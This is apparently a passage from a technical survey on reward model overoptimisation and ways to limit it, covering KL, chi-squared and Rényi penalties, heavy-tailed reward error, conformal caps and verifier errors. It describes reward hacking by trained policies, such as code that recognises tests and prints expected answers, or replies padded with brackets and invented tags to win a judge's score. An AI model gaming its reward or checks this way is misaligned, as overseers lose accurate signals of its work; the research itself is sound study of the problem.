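Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and treated the gold score as true quality.

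The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the default, and setting the default's gold score to zero, they found that these formulas fitted well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the default's level at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the score declines more slowly and returns to the default's level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the default.

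Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the default policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, but its gold score peaked higher. KL divergence is therefore of little use for judging which of two different methods has optimised too hard.

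Random error in the scores can't explain the fall by itself. If the score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, then true quality still rises on average when the score does, by a fixed fraction of the increase. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If the error has half the variance of quality, quality rises by two-thirds of a point for each extra point of score. Gao and colleagues conclude that their proxies must have had another kind of error, such as one with more extreme values or one that appears only in unusual outputs.

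"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports reinforcement learning experiments run mostly without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence, but not its gold score. The penalty acted much like early stopping, only making training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds, a developer still has to choose a penalty that stops the policy near the peak gold score, which is hard to locate without a gold model.

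### Later measurements

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits *direct alignment* methods, such as direct preference optimisation. Correcting for reply length, a common shortcut to a high score, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

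The effect of model size on overoptimisation is less clear than it seemed in 2022, and there is no settled rule. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this result with later evidence that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimises less than one with 1 billion under direct alignment. It also cites work in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more.

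Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy should move from the default, given the number of comparisons behind its reward model. In their theory, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, no method can raise the expected true reward by more than

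σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The limit σ × √(2K) applies even to a perfect reward model. The amount of data sets a second limit. The theory treats each response's reward as independent, so comparisons give information only about the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of N normally distributed rewards is roughly σ × √(2 ln N) above the average, so the second limit is roughly σ × √(2 ln(2pM)).

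If 1,000 comparisons are relevant to a prompt (pM = 1,000), the data limit is 7.6 nats. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit rises to 9.9 nats, but the maximum gain rises by only 14%. A developer should therefore let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gains. The formula does not describe how far quality falls if the policy diverges too far.

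Collecting fresh judgements also helps. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### What conditioning leaves unchanged

Suppose a program tests a model's solutions to a coding problem. Under the default policy, 40% of solutions are correct, 2% cheat by recognising the tests and printing the expected answers, and 58% fail. The program approves every correct solution and every cheating one, so the total probability of approval, Z, is 0.42. The posterior policy produces correct solutions 95.2% of the time (0.40/0.42) and cheating ones 4.8% of the time (0.02/0.42).

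Conditioning leaves correct solutions 20 times as common as cheating ones, because equally approved outputs keep their default ratio at every temperature and after any number of updates.

This holds only if the program is exactly as likely to approve cheating solutions as correct ones. If it wrongly rejects 10% of correct solutions but accepts every cheating one, cheating solutions make up 5.3% of the posterior's output at β = 1, 12.5% at β = 0.1 and 91% at β = 0.02.

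The ratio of cheating to correct solutions also stays fixed only within each problem. Suppose the default solves an easy problem correctly 80% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, while on a hard problem it is correct 1% of the time and cheats 4% of the time. If the two problems are equally common, cheating makes up 5.8% of accepted solutions. The posterior gives an accepted solution every time on both problems. It cheats 1.2% of the time on the easy one and 80% of the time on the hard one, so cheating rises to 41% of accepted solutions. Correct solutions also rise, from 40.5% to 59.4% of all output.

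### How real training departs from this

In *Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026), Li, Pandey and Chen prove that the exact KL-regularised solution leaves the cheating ratio unchanged on each problem, and note that this result was already known. They then examined whether training by gradient steps also leaves the ratio unchanged. Their network learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, a checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In one version the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in another it was the same for all 64.

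| | Wrong answers, as a share of accepted answers | Correct answers, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, different wrong answers | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, same wrong answer | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Exact conditioning would have left the share of wrong answers at about 12.8% in both versions. The difference arises because all the problems use the same network parameters. When training rewards an answer to one problem, that answer tends to become more likely on other problems. Training on problems whose checker rejects the answer lowers its probability again. If only one problem's checker accepts a wrong answer, training on the other 63 problems counteracts the increase, but if all the checkers accept it, there is no such correction.

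Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems with the same accepted wrong answer then made almost no difference. The copies still didn't match exact conditioning, because gradient training favours whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more common. Here, the more common answer was usually the correct one.

The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, and the median was below the starting level. The result was clearer with training steps three times as large. When the same wrong answer was accepted for every problem, the share of wrong answers rose in every run, by an average of 60 percentage points. With GRPO, it rose by 66 points.

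A KL penalty brought the network closer to exact conditioning, but this sometimes lowered accuracy. When each problem had a different wrong answer, a penalty with β = 0.3 restored the original share of wrong answers and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserves the default policy's mixture of honest and cheating answers, even when training without it would have increased the share of honest ones.

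The experiment also suggests that errors a checker makes on every problem should be fixed before errors specific to single problems. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. Accuracy reached 98.7% when they removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and 90.9% when they removed wrong answers specific to single problems. With the larger steps, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to language models, because the network had only about 100,000 parameters and the researchers planted the wrong answers themselves. But language models also use the same parameters for every prompt, so shared errors could do more harm there too.

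### What a checker's verdicts can't reveal

The share of correct solutions equals the acceptance rate times the honest fraction of accepted solutions. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while cheating grows from 10% to 30% of accepted solutions, the reward goes up but correct solutions fall from 45% to 42% of the total. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that correctness falls during training exactly when the loss from a growing share of cheating outweighs the gain from growing acceptance. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.)

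They also prove that a developer can't detect this from the training record alone. The checker gives the same verdicts whether or not some of the solutions it accepts are wrong, so the record of prompts, solutions and rewards is the same in both cases. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on this record can guarantee less cheating without risking fewer correct solutions. This applies to the KL penalty and any other penalty computed only from the policy and the checker's verdicts.

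The proof covers every possible division of the accepted solutions into correct and cheating ones. Developers usually know enough to rule out some of these divisions. For example, they may know that a program that recognises its tests is cheating, and they can search for such programs. Moya and colleagues propose a more general way to get information, which is to audit particular accepted solutions to establish whether they are correct. Their method adjusts training to make correct solutions more likely and the errors found by audits less likely. In tests that included a language model, auditing some of the responses reduced cheating and increased correctness.

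### Training without the KL penalty

Several developers have stopped using the KL penalty for tasks with automatic checks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) names the open-weight models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and some of the 2026 recipes that Lambert lists also omit the penalty. Developers drop it mainly to let the model move further from its starting point. The penalty also slows training, and Gao and colleagues found no improvement in true quality from it. The developers of the Kimi models kept it because it stabilises training.

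Ackermann and colleagues tested the choice on small Qwen 2.5 models learning school mathematics. In some runs a fixed rule supplied the reward, and in others a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judged the answers, given the correct one. The table shows true accuracy and includes a third method, which penalises sensitivity.

| | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
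|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Leaving out the KL penalty did no harm when a rule scored the answers, and it helped the smaller model. But when a judge scored them, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without the penalty. This training produced answers full of extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which led to undeserved high scores from the judge.

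Even a fixed rule has some risk. On a harder set of problems, a model trained without any penalty improved for 250 steps, then slowly got worse on the hardest questions while still improving on the easiest.

The KL penalty also helped more here than the 2022 experiments would suggest. In a test on general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 44.2% of the time after training without a penalty and 52.8% of the time after training with one. The researchers stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, so early stopping alone can't explain the difference. Dropping the penalty looks reasonable when the reward comes from a check that is hard to fool, but risky when it comes from a learned model.

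### Penalising sensitivity

The sensitivity penalty in the table, which Ackermann and colleagues call gradient regularisation, relies on an assumption about reward errors rather than on keeping the policy near the default. If adding a bracket sharply raises a score, the score is probably wrong, because true quality rarely changes so abruptly. A policy that exploits such an error would lose much of the reward after a small change to its parameters.

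The method therefore subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient of expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters. To estimate the effect of this term, the program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in its direction, and calculates the gradient again. This increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds taken to generate the answers.

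In the test on general instructions, the 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons with this penalty, against 52.8% with the KL penalty. The advantage was largest when the reward model was weak. However, the theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, and the method can't detect broad errors in the reward model. If a reward model gives high scores to all kinds of flattery, small changes to a flattering reply don't change the score much, so the penalty is small.

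Ackermann and colleagues also tried replacing the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, this is equivalent to lowering the temperature, but it did better on a summarisation task than any fixed temperature they tried. This is apparently because the policy moves to flatter regions of the optimisation landscape late in each round, after the reward stops rising.

### Chi-squared penalties

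Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence grows much more:

χ²(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a|s)² / π0(a|s) − 1

For the same change, the χ² divergence is about 100. Limiting this divergence also limits the damage from reward errors. If e is the root-mean-square error of the scores on the default policy's outputs, the average error under the new policy is at most e × √(1 + χ²). With e = 0.1 and χ² = 8, the average error can't exceed 0.3. But e is hard to estimate. An error of 10 points on one reply in 10,000 is enough to make e 0.1, and a test on a few hundred replies would almost certainly miss it.

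The policy that maximises expected reward minus a chi-squared penalty multiplies each default probability by a factor that increases linearly with the reward. If the factor would be negative, the output gets zero probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, no output can become more than six times as likely as under the default policy. A KL penalty with the same weight allows a factor of up to about 22,000.

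The posterior policy multiplies the default by g/Z, which is also linear in g. This is the chi-squared solution when the reward is g and the penalty has weight Z/2. For the email assistant, χ² is 0.050, so the approval model's average error under the posterior is at most 1.02 times its root-mean-square error under the default. Repeating the update or lowering β loosens this bound.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof by Huang and colleagues that best-of-n overoptimises when n is large and the reward model's error stays fixed. Huang and colleagues proposed a chi-squared method to remedy this. Aminian and colleagues found that soft best-of-n also reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

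### Limiting which situations the policy reaches

Small departures from the default policy add up over many steps, so Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed penalising differences in how often the optimised and default policies visit each situation, instead of differences in their action probabilities. Their objective is the total reward minus λ times the divergence between these visit frequencies, measured by KL or the square root of chi-squared.

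Such a penalty can work only if cheating takes the agent far enough from the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy earns a measured reward of 10, an honest improvement earns 14 at a divergence of 4, and cheating earns 30 at a divergence of 30. The honest policy beats the safe one if λ is below 1 and the cheating one if λ is above 0.62, so any value in between works. But if cheating has a divergence of only 5, the honest policy beats it only when λ is above 16, and at that strength the safe policy beats the honest one.

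*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) looked for a workable λ in four small grid games. In one, a switch makes worthless rocks pay ten times as much as diamonds, and no value of λ worked in any of ten runs. In another, the shortest route crosses a forbidden square and a supervisor is sometimes absent. A workable value existed in 40% to 100% of runs of that game, depending on the divergence and on how random the policies were. In the other two games, one existed in 0% to 60% of runs. The test compared only three finished policies (safe, honest and cheating), so it doesn't show what training with the penalty would have produced.

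The paper's own method screens experience instead. For each surprising new experience, the agent simulates further training with and without it, and discards it if learning from it would lead to a worse result by the agent's current estimates. The method did about as well as training on the true reward, but it needs some initial experience that is free of cheating.

### Penalising only uncertain outputs

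He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the KL penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. They trained an image generator to draw legible text, using a text-recognition program as the reward. Two other reward models ranked each batch of images, and an image's reward was considered doubtful if the image ranked much higher on text recognition than on the other two measures. They applied the penalty to roughly the most doubtful 10% of images.

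| | Text accuracy | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 |

The quality score comes from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training. GARDO matched the text accuracy of unpenalised training without its loss of quality. On a second task, drawing the right objects in the right arrangement, it again matched the unpenalised reward, but quality fell to 9.27. The method also updates the reference policy during training and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest, so the results are not due to the selective penalty alone. The penalty would miss any error that all three reward models share.

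### Limits calibrated to a tolerated risk

With all these penalties, the developer has to choose the strength by trial and error. Conformal methods instead let the developer choose a tolerated level of harm, then use labelled data to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy π0 and an improved but untested policy π1. They cap each action's probability at c times its value under the safe policy and then rescale:

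π(a|s) ∝ min( π1(a|s), c × π0(a|s) )

Suppose the safe policy deletes 1% of threads and the new one deletes 50%. With c = 2, the cap reduces the probability of deletion to 2%, and rescaling raises it to 3.8%. Like quantilisation, this limits probability ratios, but the developer doesn't choose the limit directly. The method reweights recorded outcomes from the safe policy to estimate how much harm each value of c would cause, including an allowance for the worst possible harm in the next case. It raises c until the estimate exceeds the tolerated level, then uses the last value that stayed within it. The average harm is then at most the tolerated level plus a small term, which depends on how much one recorded outcome can affect the choice of c.

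In a simulation of molecule design, more than 80% of an unrestricted policy's proposals eventually broke the design rules. The cap kept violations near the chosen level, and a moderate limit slightly improved the designs, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. The guarantee covers average harm, not every case, and assumes that the situations stay similar. It also depends on labels that record the actual harm. If the labels come from the same faulty approval model, the guarantee covers only harm that the model can detect.

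Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, apply the same idea to the approval rule. Another language model estimates the probability that each claim in a reply is true, given the earlier claims, and the product of these estimates is the reply's score. The system samples from the default policy conditioned on the score being above a threshold, so the approval probability is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. They use replies checked for factual errors to set the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen level, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

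The method also handles prompts for which almost no reply passes. Before conditioning, it adds a small fixed probability of declining to answer, which always passes. If this probability is 1% and a fifth of the default's replies pass, the system declines 4.8% of the time. If only one reply in 1,000 passes, it declines 91% of the time. On biographies and mathematics problems, the method gave the same guarantee as deleting doubtful claims from finished replies, and its replies were more useful.

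## Heavy-tailed reward error and bounded approval scores

A few enormous errors in a learned reward can do more damage than many small ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if enormous errors are common enough, a policy can earn arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the default policy, and still be no better than the default. An approval probability can't have errors this large because it can't exceed 1. How much this bound helps depends on what counts as approval.

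### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The important property is how quickly very high scores become rare under the default policy. The scores are heavy-tailed if the probability of scoring above t falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(at) × P(U > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive a. Otherwise, they are light-tailed.

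If P(U > t) is 1/t², one output in 10,000 has U above 100. If it is e^(−t), about one in 10^43 does. A normal distribution has an even lighter tail.

### A large reward at almost no cost

The first theorem is that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as small as one likes. A further theorem extends this to language models, which generate replies token by token.

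The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of all outputs scoring above t to c/t, where c is a constant. Outputs on the same side of the threshold keep their relative probabilities. Since the favoured outputs all score above t, the average reward rises by at least about c. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold shrinks the KL penalty towards zero while the gain stays at c or more.

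Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t² for all t above 1, and take c = 100 and t = one million. Under the default policy, one output in a trillion scores above a million, and those that do score two million on average. The new policy produces them once in 10,000 outputs, which raises the average reward from 2 to about 202. Its KL divergence from the default policy is only about 0.0017 nats. The high-scoring outputs contribute 0.0001 × ln(100,000,000), or about 0.0018 nats, and the other outputs reduce this by about 0.0001 because they become slightly rarer.

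| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | Rise in average reward | KL from default (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 200 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 200 | 0.0000024 |

With a tail of e^(−t), the same construction would gain about 100 points and cost about 100 nats at every large threshold.

The average true value hardly changes. At a threshold of one million, the new policy behaves like the default 9,999 times out of 10,000. If true values lie between −10 and 10, the one remaining output can move the average by at most 0.002. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

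The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. To test whether training could, Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, on an ordinary reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The training program adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Partway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later it wrote little except "the", and its reward passed a billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this, and the researchers added the error deliberately, so the experiment shows only that training can find such a policy when the bonus is easy to discover.

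### What light tails guarantee

If the scores are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the gain in reward shrinks to zero as the divergence does. A policy therefore can't gain a large average reward while staying very close to the default policy, but this doesn't ensure that the reward reflects true value.

Kwa and colleagues also assume that the error is independent of the true value under the default policy. Under this assumption, if both are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the best KL-regularised policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

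This follows from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the default by e^((V+X)/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor does not change the distribution of V, so the policy achieves the same true value as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. The error only moves the policy further from the default than necessary.

Independence is a demanding assumption, and weaker ones that look sufficient are not. In one of the paper's counterexamples, true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact when true value is below −1 or above 1. Otherwise it contains a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. But an extremely high score nearly always belongs to a mediocre output with a large error, so selecting for ever higher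 scores can't push the average true value beyond 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better of the mediocre outputs need less error to reach a high score.)

Dependence of this kind is probably common. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under heavy optimisation, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true quality, though they say the reward models in that study may have had heavier tails than the ones they measured.

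### Whether the posterior exists

With a raw reward, the product rule divides by W, the default policy's average of e^(r/β). If the reward has a heavy upper tail, W is infinite at every temperature, because the exponential grows faster than the probabilities shrink. With the 1/t² tail and β = 1, scores near 5 contribute about 2.4 per point of score, scores near 10 contribute 44, and scores near 20 contribute about 121,000. The posterior then doesn't exist, and the KL-regularised objective has no maximum, since some policy can always get more reward for a negligible penalty. An exponential tail, with P(U > t) = e^(−t), is a borderline case where W is finite only when β is above 1.

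Real language models have a maximum reply length, so they have finitely many possible replies and W is always finite. Even so, the posterior can concentrate on replies that the default policy almost never produces. If the 1/t² distribution stops at a score of 1,000, the posterior exists at β = 1, but more than 99% of its outputs score within five points of the maximum. The default policy produces such outputs about once in 100 million attempts. The divergence is about 19 nats, a small penalty compared with the average reward of about 999.

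With the log-approval reward, W is the default policy's average of g^(1/β), which can't exceed 1 at any temperature. The posterior therefore exists whenever the default policy has any chance of approval, however wrong the underlying scores are. Log-approval has no lower limit, but a very negative reward only makes an output rarer.

The posterior also cannot make any output more than 1/Z times as likely as it is under the default. The policy in the worked example made some outputs 100 million times as likely. If the approval model gave those outputs a probability of 1 and Z were 0.77, the posterior would make them about 1.3 times as likely, raising their probability from 1 in a trillion to 1.3 in a trillion.

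Changing the penalty is another way to deal with heavy tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order above 1. For the policy in the worked example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 9.2 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.0017. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward when the probability of a score above t falls at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ. Many heavy tails meet this condition, but a tail that falls as 1/t² does not. The 1/Z limit requires only that the average size of the error be finite, because the posterior can multiply that average by at most 1/Z.

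Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, making the reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. The outputs' scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but levelled off with the Rényi penalties. But all the runs used β = 1, and a Rényi penalty of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL penalty for the same policy, so some of the benefit may have come just from a larger penalty.

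### When approval means an extreme score

A developer can turn a heavy-tailed reward model's score into an approval probability by setting the probability to 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The posterior then exists and the 1/Z limit holds, but if the threshold is high enough, the policy is no better than the default.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the default's average as the threshold rises. The score is the sum of true value and error, and an extremely high score is almost always due to a large error, so it provides hardly any information about true value. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises indefinitely.

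As a heavy-tailed example, suppose the true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error X satisfies P(X > x) = 0.01/x² for x above 0.1. Nine errors in ten are then below 0.32, so the scores look very accurate in ordinary testing, but one error in 10,000 is above 10.

| Threshold | Share of default outputs above it | Their average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
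| 1 | 21% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.43% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.09% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.02 |

The second column is Z, so the limit on probability ratios, 1/Z, is about 230 at a threshold of 3 and a million at a threshold of 100. To keep Z from becoming tiny, "approved" should mean something like "acceptable to the overseer" rather than "among the highest scores ever seen".

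The 85th-percentile reference that Wang and colleagues use for helpfulness meets this condition. Since 15% of default replies have an approval probability of at least one half, Z is at least 0.075, and no reply can become more than about 13 times as likely at β = 1. The guarantee is weaker at lower temperatures, with a limit of about 6,800 times at β = 0.1.

Lowering β also has a mild effect similar to raising the threshold. To get half the maximum weight, a reply must match the reference's score at β = 1, exceed it by 2.6 points at β = 0.1, and exceed it by 4.3 points at β = 0.02. If the scores are on a sensible scale, even the lowest of these β values does not require an extreme score, such as a million.

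### Bounding each reward or bounding the average

To remove the incentive to seek enormous scores, a developer has to bound the reward of each output, not just the average reward. Kwa and colleagues warn against maximising σ(average of U) minus a KL penalty, where σ is a function with an upper limit, such as the sigmoid.

In the worked example, the default's average reward is 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. If the policy produces an output with a score of about two million once in 10,000 times, the average rises to 202, and σ(202) is practically 1. The policy then gets almost all the reward available while diverging from the default by 0.0017 nats. Improving its other outputs would lower the objective, since it would increase the penalty and add almost nothing to the reward.

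If the developer instead applies σ to each output before averaging, the same change can raise the average by at most 0.0001, because it affects only one output in 10,000. To get an average near 1, the policy has to score well on nearly all its outputs. Approval probabilities and log-approval rewards work this way.

Limiting the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either, nor does adjusting β to keep the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues expect a policy under such a limit to use very little of the allowed divergence to improve real quality. They argue from a simple model, without a proof, that once the rewards for cheating are enormous, giving up some quality to cheat more severely raises the average reward further.

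Bounded rewards lose important information when true value itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where a few huge gains and losses can matter more than everything else. If its developer clips the rewards, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. An approval probability also can't represent one approved trade being worth a thousand times as much as another. Much less is lost in a task like answering email, where few replies are a thousand times better than a good one.

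### Are the tails of real reward models heavy?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia model's scores for random text were roughly normal, and so were Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to interpret, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier, but a random-text generator is not a realistic default policy.

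Sampling is unlikely to find outputs that occur once in a trillion attempts, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to find inputs that break language models' safeguards. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, but Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Keeping only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's outputs would give the same divergence and raise the average reward far more.

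They concluded that these models' scores appeared light-tailed, and that heavy-tailed errors were therefore unlikely. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed score doesn't strictly prove that its error is light-tailed. They also warned that future reward models may be different.

Later measurements mostly agree that reward scores are light-tailed on ordinary outputs. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) shows two sets of 5,000 completions of a mathematical answer, scored by a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. In both sets, the bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Zhang and colleagues also describe open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

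*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails that range from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but it rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. "Heavy" there means that many replies score near the maximum, so the finding doesn't contradict the other results.

Estimates of tail shape need a lot of data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied toxicity scores, which raise the same statistical problem as rewards. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was a thirtieth as large. Kwa and colleagues' sample of Llama's text has only 800 scores in its top 5%, so they could easily have missed a slightly heavy tail, to which the theorem would still apply. Zhou also found that scores between 0 and 1 looked heavy-tailed, but light-tailed once converted to log-odds.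 A developer who tests an approval model's tails should therefore use its logits.

A light tail measured on the default policy's outputs also may not stay light during training. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model with strings of tokens that could be nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's score eventually fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. The reward model was given the response without the prompt, which made it an easier target than in a normal training setup.

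Even reward errors with normal tails can cause problems when they depend on the true value. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more.

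Suppose half the answers are correct. Scores for correct answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Of the answers that score above 3, 87% are correct. Only half of those above 6 are correct, and the proportion keeps falling at higher thresholds. With the raw score as the reward, the exact KL-regularised policy is correct 80% of the time at β = 1 and 0.4% of the time at β = 0.2. So a developer who knows that a reward model's tails are light still has reason to avoid extreme thresholds and very low temperatures.

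## When the default policy is an imperfect imitation

The limits described so far all restrict how far a new policy can move from the default policy. Developers usually trust the default because it imitates people they trust, but no imitation is perfect. If the default sometimes does things those people would never do, a new policy can stay close to it while behaving quite unlike them.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable agent could exploit the gap between the default policy and the behaviour it imitates, and that a limit on KL divergence wouldn't reliably prevent this.

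### Closeness to the imitation

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so an agent can be close to an imitation of people, and the imitation close to the people, while the agent is far from the people. Suppose people never delete email threads, and the imitation deletes one in 100 but otherwise takes actions in the same proportions as they do. Then KL(people ‖ imitation) is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take. An agent allowed a divergence of 0.1 nats from the imitation could delete 8% of threads.

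Training an imitation on recorded behaviour minimises KL(people ‖ imitation), the mass-covering direction, so the imitation is penalised only slightly for giving a little probability to an action people never take. Reinforcement learning can then increase that probability if the reward favours the action.

### Behaviour that an imitator can't rule out

A Bayesian imitator considers many models of how people act, weights them by how well they have predicted the record so far, and averages their predictions. In familiar situations, most of the bad models have little weight because they have already predicted badly. In a situation without precedent, models that have always made the same predictions can make different ones, and the record can't be used to tell which is right.

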